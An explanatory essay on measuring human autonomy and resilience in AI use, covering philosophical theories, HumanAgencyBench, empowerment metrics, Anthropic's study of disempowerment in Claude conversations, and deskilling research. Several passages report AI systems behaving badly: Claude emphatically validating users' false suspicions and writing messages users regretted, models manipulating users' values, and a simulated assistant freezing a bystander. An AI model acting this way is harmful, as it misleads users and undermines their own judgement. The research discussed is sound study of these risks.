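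Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous person also needs an adequate range of options. He imagined a man who falls into a pit and spends the rest of his life there with enough food to survive. The man can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. He may endorse each decision, but he has no say over anything important.

Relational theorists stress that people develop and keep their autonomy with the support of others. Paul Benson, for example, argues that an autonomous person must have enough self-worth to trust her own judgement. A claimant whom officials have treated as a liar for months may lose that trust even if every form and appeal route is still available to her. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025) applies a similar idea to machine-learning decisions and argues that protecting autonomy also means protecting privacy, justice and transparency.

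Some of these theorists go further and say that people are not autonomous if others severely constrain how they form their plans. Critics reply that a woman who freely enters a strict convent would then lack autonomy by definition, and that the definition would include a judgement about how people should live. A benefits office that adopted the stronger view would have to assess whether claimants' families and churches constrain them in this way, as well as whether its chatbot does.

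*Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2023) separates authenticity from agency in AI policy. Authenticity concerns whether a person's beliefs and motives are her own, so a chatbot that shames claimants out of appealing damages their authenticity. Agency concerns whether she can act on those beliefs and motives, so a chatbot that accepts appeals only from people with a smartphone damages the agency of those without one. Accepting appeals on paper as well would fix only the agency problem.

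### Asking people how free they feel

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness (a sense of connection with others) to do well. In this theory, autonomy means acting willingly, not necessarily alone. A patient who takes her doctor's advice is acting autonomously if she agrees with it, but not if she takes it to avoid a scolding. This view of autonomy is close to Frankfurt's idea of endorsement.

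Beiwen Chen, Maarten Vansteenkiste and colleagues published a widely used scale based on the theory in 2015. It has 24 statements, eight for each need, and people rate how true each one is from 1 to 5. Four of the autonomy statements concern satisfaction, such as whether your decisions reflect what you really want, and four concern frustration, such as whether you feel forced to do things you wouldn't choose. Researchers average the two sets separately because a lack of satisfaction differs from active pressure. A bored claimant with nothing to decide might score 2 on both, while one who must attend weekly interviews at the office might score 2 for satisfaction and 5 for frustration.

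Rafael Calvo and Dorian Peters brought these ideas into technology design. In a 2018 model they developed with Ryan, designers ask about people's needs at several levels, including the decision to adopt a technology, its interface, the task, and life as a whole. The answers can differ between levels. Claimants may report high autonomy at the interface because they like being able to pause the chat, change its language and correct their answers. But they may have had no choice about using the chatbot, and the process may require so much evidence that they spend their evenings photographing receipts. An office that asked only about the interface would miss both problems. In 2020 Calvo, Peters and others used the same approach to examine YouTube's video recommendations.

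These scales have an advantage over click data because only the claimant knows whether she withdrew her claim willingly. People who report more autonomy also tend to report better emotional well-being. But the scales depend on people noticing when they lack autonomy.

People sometimes stop wanting what they can't have, which philosophers call adaptive preference formation. Jon Elster illustrated it with the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides it doesn't want them. This adaptation is one of Sen's reasons for distrusting satisfaction as a measure, and several feminist philosophers have found it among people who live under oppressive social norms. Suppose the office closes its phone line, and claimants' average autonomy score falls from 3.8 to 3.3 but returns to 3.8 within a year. We couldn't tell from the score alone whether the chatbot had improved or claimants had stopped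 expecting to talk to anyone.

AI systems may also produce such preferences. A recommender that keeps showing someone the same narrow range of jobs may lead her to want only those jobs, and she will then truthfully say that its suggestions suit her.

But not every adjustment is a loss of autonomy. A runner who ruins her knee and takes up swimming has adapted her preferences sensibly, and discounting her new enthusiasm would be insulting. Elster distinguished deliberately reshaping one's desires from the unnoticed process in the fable, but questionnaires about current feelings can't show which of the two has occurred.

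The office could tell a random half of claimants about an option that few of them know, such as a review by a caseworker, and then ask all claimants how free they felt when they made their last decision. If the informed half gave lower ratings, that would show that the usual scores depend partly on claimants not knowing their options. The experiment would miss people who have known about the review for years and have given up on it, and they may have adapted most.

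### Scoring the assistant's behaviour

An evaluator can test how the assistant behaves without asking users anything. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) define human agency as the capacity to "willfully shape" one's future by acting in one's environment, and test six behaviours they think support it. ImpactBench later drew on this benchmark for some of its metrics.

For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages from imaginary users and rated their quality. The team kept the best 2,000, grouped them into 500 clusters by similarity, and took the most central message from each. It then gave the resulting 500 varied tests per behaviour, 3,000 in all, to 25 models.

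OpenAI's o3 then acted as the LLM judge. Each reply starts with 10 points and loses some for every fault on a list. In one test of whether models encourage learning, a statistics student asks for help understanding a puzzling result but doesn't want it explained directly. A reply that explained it anyway lost 7 points for giving the answer, 5 for a method that required no thought, 4 for asking no guiding questions and 2 for offering no direction for further learning. These deductions total 18, so the reply scored zero, the minimum. Another reply asked whether the student had considered what the statistic measures, suggested a small experiment, and kept all 10 points.

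| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | What earns a high score | Average of 25 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | Asking for it | 24.2% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | Declining and explaining the model's limits | 33.0% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | Guiding without giving the answer | 33.5% |
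| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | Leaving the decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long passage | Pointing it out unprompted | 39.6% |
| Avoid value manipulation | States an odd value and a choice that tests it | Helping the user act on that value | 42.1% |

The averages are weak evidence about current assistants because they mix older and newer models, all 25 of which date from 2025 or earlier. Twelve older models scored below 10 per cent for asking clarifying questions, while GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, then some of the newest, were among those that scored between 62 and 81 per cent.

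Newer models sometimes scored worse. On social boundaries, the Claude 3.5 models scored between 89 and 94 per cent, and the Claude 4 models between 12 and 24 per cent. Sturgeon and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that developers may have incentives not to build models that refuse close relationships. Autonomy-related behaviour can therefore change sharply between versions, so the benefits office should retest its chatbot whenever the supplier replaces the model. It is less clear whether the fall harmed anyone, because the rubric treats agreeing to be someone's companion as a fault, and some people who knowingly choose an AI companion would disagree.

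### Following users and resisting them

To score well on all six behaviours, a model must be willing both to follow a user's wishes and to refuse them. To avoid value manipulation, it must respect the user's values even when they are strange. In these tests a user might care more about palindromes than money, and a model loses points for steering her back towards money. Encouraging learning also means following instructions, because the student has asked not to be told the answer. But when a user asks the model to decide whether she should quit her job, and says she will do whatever it recommends, the model scores well only if it declines. The test messages include reasons why it should decide, such as the user's stress. Correcting misinformation falls somewhere in between, since the model contradicts the user but doesn't refuse a request.

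The companies' scores reflect this tension. Anthropic's models did best overall and averaged 59.5 per cent for deferring important decisions, but they did worst at avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1 per cent. xAI's models scored 52.0 per cent for avoiding value manipulation but only 17.8 per cent for deferring decisions. A single average would hide this difference, and an office that wanted a better average could get it from either a more obedient chatbot or a more resistant one.

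The theories of autonomy don't settle which kind of chatbot the office should use. Suppose an exhausted claimant asks the chatbot to choose between two appeal routes. Declining leaves the decision to her, but if she has thought about it and wants to delegate, declining also overrides her decision to do so. People often delegate decisions to lawyers and doctors. Whether developers should train models to resist users for the users' own good is a question about paternalism that can't be resolved from the benchmark's scores.

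The scores also depend on the judge. In a separate study, 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 replies, with about five assessments of each. The judge, o3, agreed with the average human score more closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.583) than a typical crowdworker agreed with the average of the others (0.320). This is useful evidence of consistency, but a crowd can share a mistaken idea of autonomy, and few crowdworkers are experts on teaching or emotional dependence. When o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same replies, they agreed almost completely on deferring decisions (0.927) and least on encouraging learning (0.627). ImpactBench's experts also had trouble agreeing on what it means to support a learner.

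Each test consists of one message and one reply, so the benchmark can't detect a chatbot that respects a user's choice at first but pressures them into changing it by the tenth message. Sturgeon and colleagues present the benchmark as a diagnostic tool and say that developers should not use its scores as optimisation targets. If they did, the easiest way to raise a model's score for asking clarifying questions might be to make it ask one every time, even when a claimant has already given the office all the information it needs.

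### Counting the outcomes a person can bring about

Empowerment is a measure from information theory that requires no questionnaire or judge. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 to explain how animals and robots might behave sensibly without a specific goal. Their 2008 paper, *Keep Your Options Open*, compares it to mobility in board games such as Othello, where players benefit from keeping many moves available.

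Let *A* be a person's action and *S* the state of the world that follows. The mutual information between them is

*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)

where *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the resulting state, in bits, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. If knowing what someone did removes a lot of uncertainty about what happens, her actions have a lot of influence. Empowerment is the largest value this quantity can take over all the ways she might choose between her actions:

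*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

Suppose a refused claimant can accept the decision, ask the office to look again, appeal to a tribunal or claim a different benefit. If each action reliably leads to a different state, the maximum comes from treating the four actions as equally likely. Then *H*(*S*) = log₂ 4 = 2, her choice fully determines the resulting state, and her empowerment is 2 bits. If an assistant narrows her options to the first two, her empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If it leaves her only one possible outcome, her empowerment is 0 bits.

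The measure also distinguishes influence from variety. An office could lose so much paperwork that one of the four outcomes happens at random, whatever the claimant does. All four would still occur, so *H*(*S*) would still be 2 bits. But knowing her action would no longer help to predict the outcome, so *H*(*S* | *A*) would also be 2 bits and her empowerment would be zero. A list of claimants' formal rights would be the same for both offices.

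Empowerment also avoids the problem of adaptive preferences, because it does not depend on what people want. If the office abolishes appeals, a claimant loses an option even if she gave up on appealing years ago. For the same reason, empowerment does not distinguish important options from trivial ones. Suppose the chatbot removes every way to challenge a refusal but lets claimants choose among eight typefaces for the refusal letter. Eight distinct outcomes give 3 bits, so by this measure the change has empowered them. Raz's man in the pit could also score highly if each way of scratching himself counted as a separate outcome.

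In practice, evaluators decide what counts as a distinct state, and could treat two letters as the same if they differ only in typeface. This solves the problem but relies on a judgement about what matters, which the mathematics had seemed to make unnecessary. Empowerment also does not measure authenticity. A claimant whom the chatbot has tricked into hating the idea of an appeal still has the full 2 bits.

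Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that the information-theoretic measure lacks a clear link to achieving goals. Inspired by Sen's capability approach, they start with a wide set of possible goals and estimate how likely a person is to attain each one, with a discount for delay. If *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on are these likelihoods, then in the version they favour her power is

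log₂(*C*₁² + *C*₂² + …)

If she can certainly attain each of four goals, her power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, as before. Squaring the likelihoods gives more weight to goals she can reliably attain. If she has only an even chance of attaining each of the four, the squares sum to 4 × 0.5² = 1 and her power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits, whereas two certain goals give 1 bit. The estimates can also account for what people know and how well they plan, so an appeal route that no claimant can find adds little to their measured power.

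One of the axioms behind Heitzig and Potham's formula, neutrality, requires it to treat all goals alike. If the set includes eight goals about typefaces and four about appeals, typefaces count for more than appeals. Nussbaum avoids this by listing the ten capabilities she considers central, but Heitzig and Potham regard such lists as hard to compile and want an AI system that needs no deep understanding of what people value. They derived their measure from axioms and worked out its likely consequences in simple situations, but left experiments to later work.

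### Training assistants to empower people

Some researchers already use empowerment as a training objective. An assistant normally has to guess what the user wants, and it can do harm if it guesses wrong. Training it to give the user more control over what happens next removes the need to guess. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains assistants on "effective empowerment", which is the mutual information between the person's actual actions and future states while the assistant is helping, rather than the theoretical maximum.

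Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, adapted the idea to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Programmers complain that such assistants start well but then write too much, making design choices that someone has to undo. The team reasoned that a programmer exercises little influence when she types something entirely predictable, and a lot when she makes a choice nobody could have foreseen. They concluded that the assistant should write only the predictable part.

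To build the training data, the researchers cut thousands of attempted solutions to programming problems, each at a random point. A language model estimated the probability of the text that followed, and they kept the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. They then trained the assistant to produce those continuations. The version they later gave to people used a threshold of about 1 in 16 for the whole continuation.

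Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained one whose suggestions the researchers capped at 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researchers running the sessions knew which was which. Fourteen participants said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, against 333) and shorter ones (44 characters, against 82). People accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent for the untrained assistant, and deleted less of what they had accepted.

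This is encouraging, but the study tested only competitive programming problems, and people may simply like shorter suggestions. It also measured enjoyment, which is a weak guide to autonomy. The method leaves a choice to the user only when a language model can't easily predict it, but predictable choices can matter too, and people who have lost hope may be very predictable. If most refused claimants give up, a form-filling assistant trained in the same way might predict that a claimant will withdraw and fill in the withdrawal for them.

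An assistant that empowers its user can also disempower someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that reserves all the good meeting rooms for one manager. They simulated the problem on a five-by-five grid, where a user and a bystander each tried to reach their own goals and an assistant moved boxes to help the user. One kind of assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. The researchers counted a bystander as disempowered if she had less influence over her future than she would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

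| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses: assistant maximises user's empowerment | Bystander loses: assistant infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% of layouts | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

With 100 layouts per row, chance could easily explain the differences in the first two rows, but not those in the last two. The assistant that inferred goals apparently learned to freeze the bystander because she got in the way. Neither kind of assistant had information about what the bystander wanted, and sometimes the assistant harmed her by doing nothing, for instance by leaving her trapped behind a box that the user never needed to pass.

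Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where the original had disempowered her and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. These are tiny artificial worlds, and the frequencies don't carry over to real offices, but the mechanism could. If one claimant's assistant books every early appointment as a precaution, her options grow and everyone else waits longer. A survey of that assistant's users would not detect the longer waits.

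### Disempowerment in real conversations

The largest study of autonomy in actual AI use comes from Anthropic, with co-authors from other institutions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements aren't really hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Losing a skill counts only if she needs it to see the situation accurately, make her own value judgements or act on her values, so someone who uses GPS instead of navigating by the stars is no less empowered.

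A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so the team looked mainly for disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these results. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as routine technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. Researchers saw summaries of groups of conversations and did not read users' chats without permission.

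The most common severe problem was potential distortion of reality, which occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Typically, Claude emphatically agreed with a user's suspicion, such as that colleagues were secretly watching him. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, though each still occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. In one kind, users asked Claude to judge people in their lives and accepted verdicts such as "toxic". In the other, users let Claude make personal decisions and sent the messages it wrote without changing them.

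The rates varied widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with around 5 per cent for health and under 1 per cent for software development. Software made up about 40 per cent of all conversations, which partly explains why the overall rate is so much lower than the rate for personal topics. A benefits office's conversations are likely to resemble the personal ones more closely.

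Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users had apparently adopted a false belief and often acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018 per cent, they had acted against their own values. Many in this group had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". This is a clear case of people failing to endorse their own actions, in Frankfurt's sense. These rates are probably too low, since the team could count only people who revealed the problem in the same conversation.

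The ratings are less precise than the decimals suggest. Over 95 per cent of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a rating that close can still confuse moderate with severe. The figures cover one company's users and models that now have successors. Anthropic studied its own product, and although it published the classifier's instructions, outsiders can't rerun them on the same conversations. The word "potential" also matters, because some people who ask for a complete script know exactly what they want to say but struggle to put it into words.

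The team analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. That could mean people like having their judgement replaced, or just that they like getting a direct answer.

Among the conversations in which harm had apparently occurred, ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values or accepted a judgement that wasn't theirs, probably because many of them had already expressed regret. Ratings were above average where users had adopted false beliefs. People can give a chatbot a low rating for a loss of autonomy they have noticed, but someone who now believes that his family is spying on him thinks the chatbot has helped him see the truth.

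The benefits office could therefore learn more by following up a month after claimants withdraw a claim or drop an appeal. A caseworker could check the chatbot transcript for false statements, tell claimants what other options they had, and ask whether they stand by the decision. Those who do may still have lowered their expectations after years of refusals. But if many say they would have continued had they known, the office should reopen their claims as well as correct the chatbot.

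## Can resilience be measured?

A claims office can measure its resilience fairly directly by switching the AI off for a day and counting how many claims it still settles. Researchers have similarly tested doctors and students without the AI they had been using, with conflicting results. Measures of resilience for whole societies are mostly proposals.

### Three meanings

Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, separated two meanings of resilience that ecologists had been conflating. Engineering resilience is how well a system resists a disturbance and how fast it returns to normal. Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance the system can absorb before it turns into a different kind of system.

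His examples show how a system can lose ecological resilience while its output looks excellent. Wild herds in eastern and southern Africa used to graze the grassland hard and then leave it to recover, which kept a balance between deep-rooted grasses that survive drought and more productive grasses that don't. Ranchers replaced the herds with a steady, moderate number of cattle, and the productive grasses took over. The land yielded more until a drought that it would once have survived turned it into scrub, which can be practically irreversible. In eastern Canada, foresters sprayed insecticide against the spruce budworm in the 1950s and 1960s and saved the paper industry's trees. The industry then built more mills, which left the economy more exposed to a worse outbreak.

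Something similar could happen at the benefits office. If AI decides nearly every claim for five years, experienced caseworkers leave and nobody trains replacements. If the supplier then goes bankrupt, the office can't simply go back to deciding claims by hand.

Resilience can also mean a person's capacity to cope. Psychologists usually measure this with questionnaires. The Brief Resilience Scale, for instance, has six statements about how easily people recover from stress and setbacks. The answers describe how people see themselves, and someone who has always had a chatbot's help may not know how well they would cope without it.

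An evaluator can use records of past failures to measure how quickly an AI system or organisation recovers. The size of shock an organisation can absorb is harder to measure because finding the limit means exceeding it, so evaluators have to rely on simulations and partial tests. For individual users, the most informative test is to take the AI away and see what they can do without it.

### The area lost in a failure

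Earthquake engineers, following a 2003 proposal by Michel Bruneau and colleagues, measure how much service a community loses between a disturbance and full recovery. If *Q*₀ is normal performance and *Q*(*t*) is performance at time *t*, the resilience loss is

*L* = ∫ (*Q*₀ − *Q*(*t*)) d*t*

from the moment of failure to the moment of recovery. On a graph, it is the area between the normal line and the actual one.

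Suppose office A settles 100 claims a day with its AI and 20 without it. The AI fails for five days, and the office then returns steadily to normal over the next ten. It settles 80 × 5 = 400 fewer claims during the failure. The shortfall during the recovery forms a triangle on the graph and adds another ½ × 80 × 10 = 400 claims, so *L* is 800. Office B gives its caseworkers more of the work to keep them in practice. It settles 90 claims a day with its AI and 70 without it, so *L* for the same failure is 20 × 5 + ½ × 20 × 10 = 200.

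The measure treats a loss of 80 claims on one day as equal to a loss of 20 a day for four days, though claimants might find one much easier to bear than the other. It also compares each office only with its own normal output, so an office that worked by hand and settled only ten claims a day would get a perfect score if it kept up that rate during a power cut.

### What resilience costs

To compare total output, suppose that both offices return to normal as soon as the AI does. If the AI fails on *d* days out of 100, the offices settle

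A: 100 × (100 − *d*) + 20*d* = 10,000 − 80*d*

B: 90 × (100 − *d*) + 70*d* = 9,000 − 20*d*

These are equal when 60*d* = 1,000, or *d* ≈ 16.7.

| Days of failure in 100 | Claims settled by A | Claims settled by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 5 | 9,600 | 8,900 |
| 10 | 9,200 | 8,800 |
| 17 | 8,640 | 8,660 |
| 30 | 7,600 | 8,400 |

With five days of failure, A averages 96 claims a day and B averages 89. A manager who saw only the averages would choose A without learning that its service nearly stops on those five days. After 100 days without a failure, the manager could not detect this difference from any of the figures.

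But the manager might be right to choose A. B handles ten fewer claims on every normal day and 50 more on each day of failure, so it handles more overall only if the AI is down more than one day in six. Few offices would keep a supplier that unreliable. If failures are rare and mild, choosing B just makes more people wait for their money. Holling gives an example from nature of fragility that brings an advantage. Birds and mammals have flourished even though they hold their body temperature within a narrow band close to the lethal limit and survive a range of internal temperatures of only about 20 degrees, compared with 40 for cold-blooded land animals.

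A claim left unsettled during a failure may do more harm than one left unsettled on an ordinary day, perhaps because thousands of people miss their rent at the same time and advice charities can't cope. If it does five times the harm, the break-even point falls from 17 days of failure to about four.

It also changes if there aren't enough claims to keep both offices busy. Suppose 85 arrive each day. Both offices keep up in normal times, so A's extra speed only helps it clear a backlog. After ten days of failure, A has 650 unsettled claims and needs 43 days to clear them, while B has 150 and needs 30. Suppose also that an office with more than 500 unsettled claims has to stop examining them individually. A would reach that limit on the eighth day of a failure and B on the 34th. If a better AI let A settle 110 claims a day, A would clear its backlog in 26 days, sooner than B, but would still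 reach the limit on the eighth day. A would then have more engineering resilience and B more ecological resilience.

All of this depends on the figures of 20 and 70, which an office should measure rather than guess. It can do this by running regular days without AI, preferably unannounced, since staff with a week to prepare will do better than they would in a real failure. An old result is a poor guide because caseworkers may be losing the skill it measured.

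### Doctors without their AI

The most discussed evidence that professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compared examinations at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. After introducing the AI, the centres used it on some days and not on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

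In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower.

The study was observational, and AI wasn't the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795. The new patients may have been healthier in ways that age and sex don't capture. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each inspection took.

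The results with AI switched on add to the doubt. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of these patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Lost skill could explain the lower rate if the AI made up for only part of the loss. It would also be explained if the later patients were healthier, since detection rates would then fall both with and without AI.

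*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections, including that neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds. Adenomas found per examination fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. Detection of advanced adenomas stayed level, at 0.062 and 0.063, but they are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of almost half.

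A larger Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This measure is easier to use because it needs no laboratory, but it relies on doctors' estimates of size.

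| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 per cent lower in the last phase, with an interval from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher, which excludes a loss as large as the Polish one. But AI had not helped these doctors, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors had on average 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did no more than 25 examinations in that phase.

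Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If so, the effect may be a temporary lapse of attention. The Japanese study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) fits this explanation less well. One hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection in the other rooms did not decline, though ordinary learning over that time could have concealed some loss there too. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a later review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which seems right. A lasting loss of skill now looks less likely than it did in 2025.

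Even a temporary lapse would matter to the benefits office. When an AI system fails, staff are used to having it, so the Polish situation resembles a real failure more closely than the Norwegian one.

### Students and two kinds of tutor

Unlike those doctors, who already had their skill, people who use AI while learning a skill may never acquire it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a randomised trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students practised and then sat a closed-book exam on very similar problems. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with their books only, with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or with GPT Tutor. GPT Tutor had the correct solution, a list from teachers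 of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints and withhold the answer.

An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores behind the headline percentages.

| Group | Practice score (out of 1) | Exam score without AI (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Books only | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| GPT Base | 0.14 higher (48%) | 0.05 lower (17%) |
| GPT Tutor | 0.36 higher (127%) | No detectable difference |

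Students with GPT Base mostly asked for the answer. Its answers were right only 51 per cent of the time, but students made no more mistakes on an exam problem when GPT Base had got the matching practice problem wrong, which suggests that they were copying without reading closely. The GPT Base group did not notice that they had learned less, and the GPT Tutor group wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. An evaluator who relied on students' own reports of how much they had learned would have misjudged both tutors.

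The exam came straight after practice, so the trial doesn't show how long the harm lasts. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways: it had accurate solutions, and it did not reveal them to students. The trial can't separate the effects of these two differences. Although GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, its students did no better in the exam than students who had only books. ImpactBench's learning scores aren't backed by an outcome test like this one.

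### Later experiments

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports similar harm in American adults after 10 to 15 minutes. In the first experiment, people solved 12 problems with fractions, with or without GPT-5, and then three more alone. Those who had used the AI skipped more of the last three and solved 57 per cent of them, against 74 per cent for the others. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, tested everyone before introducing the AI. This time the AI group solved 71 per cent, against 77 per cent for the others, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers and lost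 the AI without warning, so annoyance may explain some of the gap.

Undergraduates in another trial learned more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards. A week later, they scored 3.9 points higher and wrote better essays, again without AI.

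The task probably explains much of the disagreement. An explanation can do a lot to help a student understand gene editing, but learning to work with fractions takes practice. How people use the AI also seems to matter. Most of Contractor and Reyes's AI users asked for explanations, and only 9 per cent mainly had the AI do the work. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61 per cent mainly asked for answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65 per cent of the problems, compared with 76 per cent for people who had asked for hints. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start. The same caution applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles in which people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone.

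Results for workers are also mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite one study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In another study they cite, programmers who used AI to learn a new software library did substantially worse on a test without it. If caseworkers are similar, the benefits office should worry most about its trainees.

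Habits also seem to be changing outside experiments. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026) analysed 3.2 million learning interactions on ALEKS, a mathematics platform owned by their employer, McGraw Hill. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, fell by 26.9 per cent, while ten-year-olds' time did not detectably change. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto conclude that students also learned less, which would suggest that the drop was not just a result of more efficient study.

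Designers can reduce the damage. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that users were less inclined to let an AI assistant answer for them when they received feedback on how they were using it. It remains harder to get people to perform better alone than they would have if they had never used AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) proposes a standard procedure for testing people after assistance ends, which would make such results easier to compare.

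Losing a skill matters most where the AI may fail or where somebody has to catch its mistakes. Aviation regulators faced this problem with autopilot, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed.

### Indicators for a society

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, but people who value it rarely say how to measure it. Randazzo's *The future of human dignity and agency depends upon institutional design* describes resilience as sustaining autonomy when technology mediates people's lives, and lists cognitive, institutional, professional, legal and cultural dimensions of adaptation. Each dimension would still need an indicator.

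Fallback capacity, the share of normal service an organisation can provide without AI, is the easiest to define. It is 20 per cent for office A and 78 per cent for office B (70 out of 90). Simply adding up the offices' capacity would not give a reliable national figure, because several offices may be counting on the same staff. If ten offices all plan to call in the same 50 retired caseworkers, each plan would work if only that office lost its AI, but most would fail if all ten lost it on the same morning. Financial regulators already ask for something close to a measure of fallback capacity. British banks must set a limit on how much disruption each important service can tolerate, and show that they could stay within it in a severe but plausible scenario.

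Economists measure dependence on a few suppliers with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds the squares of the suppliers' market shares. Five equal suppliers give an index of 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, and a single supplier gives 1. But if all five build on the same company's language model, one fault can stop every office in the country while the index is still 0.2. Market share can also understate the damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1 per cent of the total, but airlines, hospitals and banks depended on them. A useful indicator would therefore need to account for suppliers' own suppliers and weight each service by how badly people need it.

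Speed of adaptation is the hardest measure to interpret. A government could record how long displaced workers take to find jobs, or how long regulators take to act on a new harm, but a fast response can be a bad one. One observer could count the EU's postponement of its AI Act's high-risk duties as quick adaptation, and another as backsliding. Measuring how quickly a society returns to its earlier state has the weakness Holling found in engineering resilience, because after a large enough change the earlier state may no longer be available or desirable.

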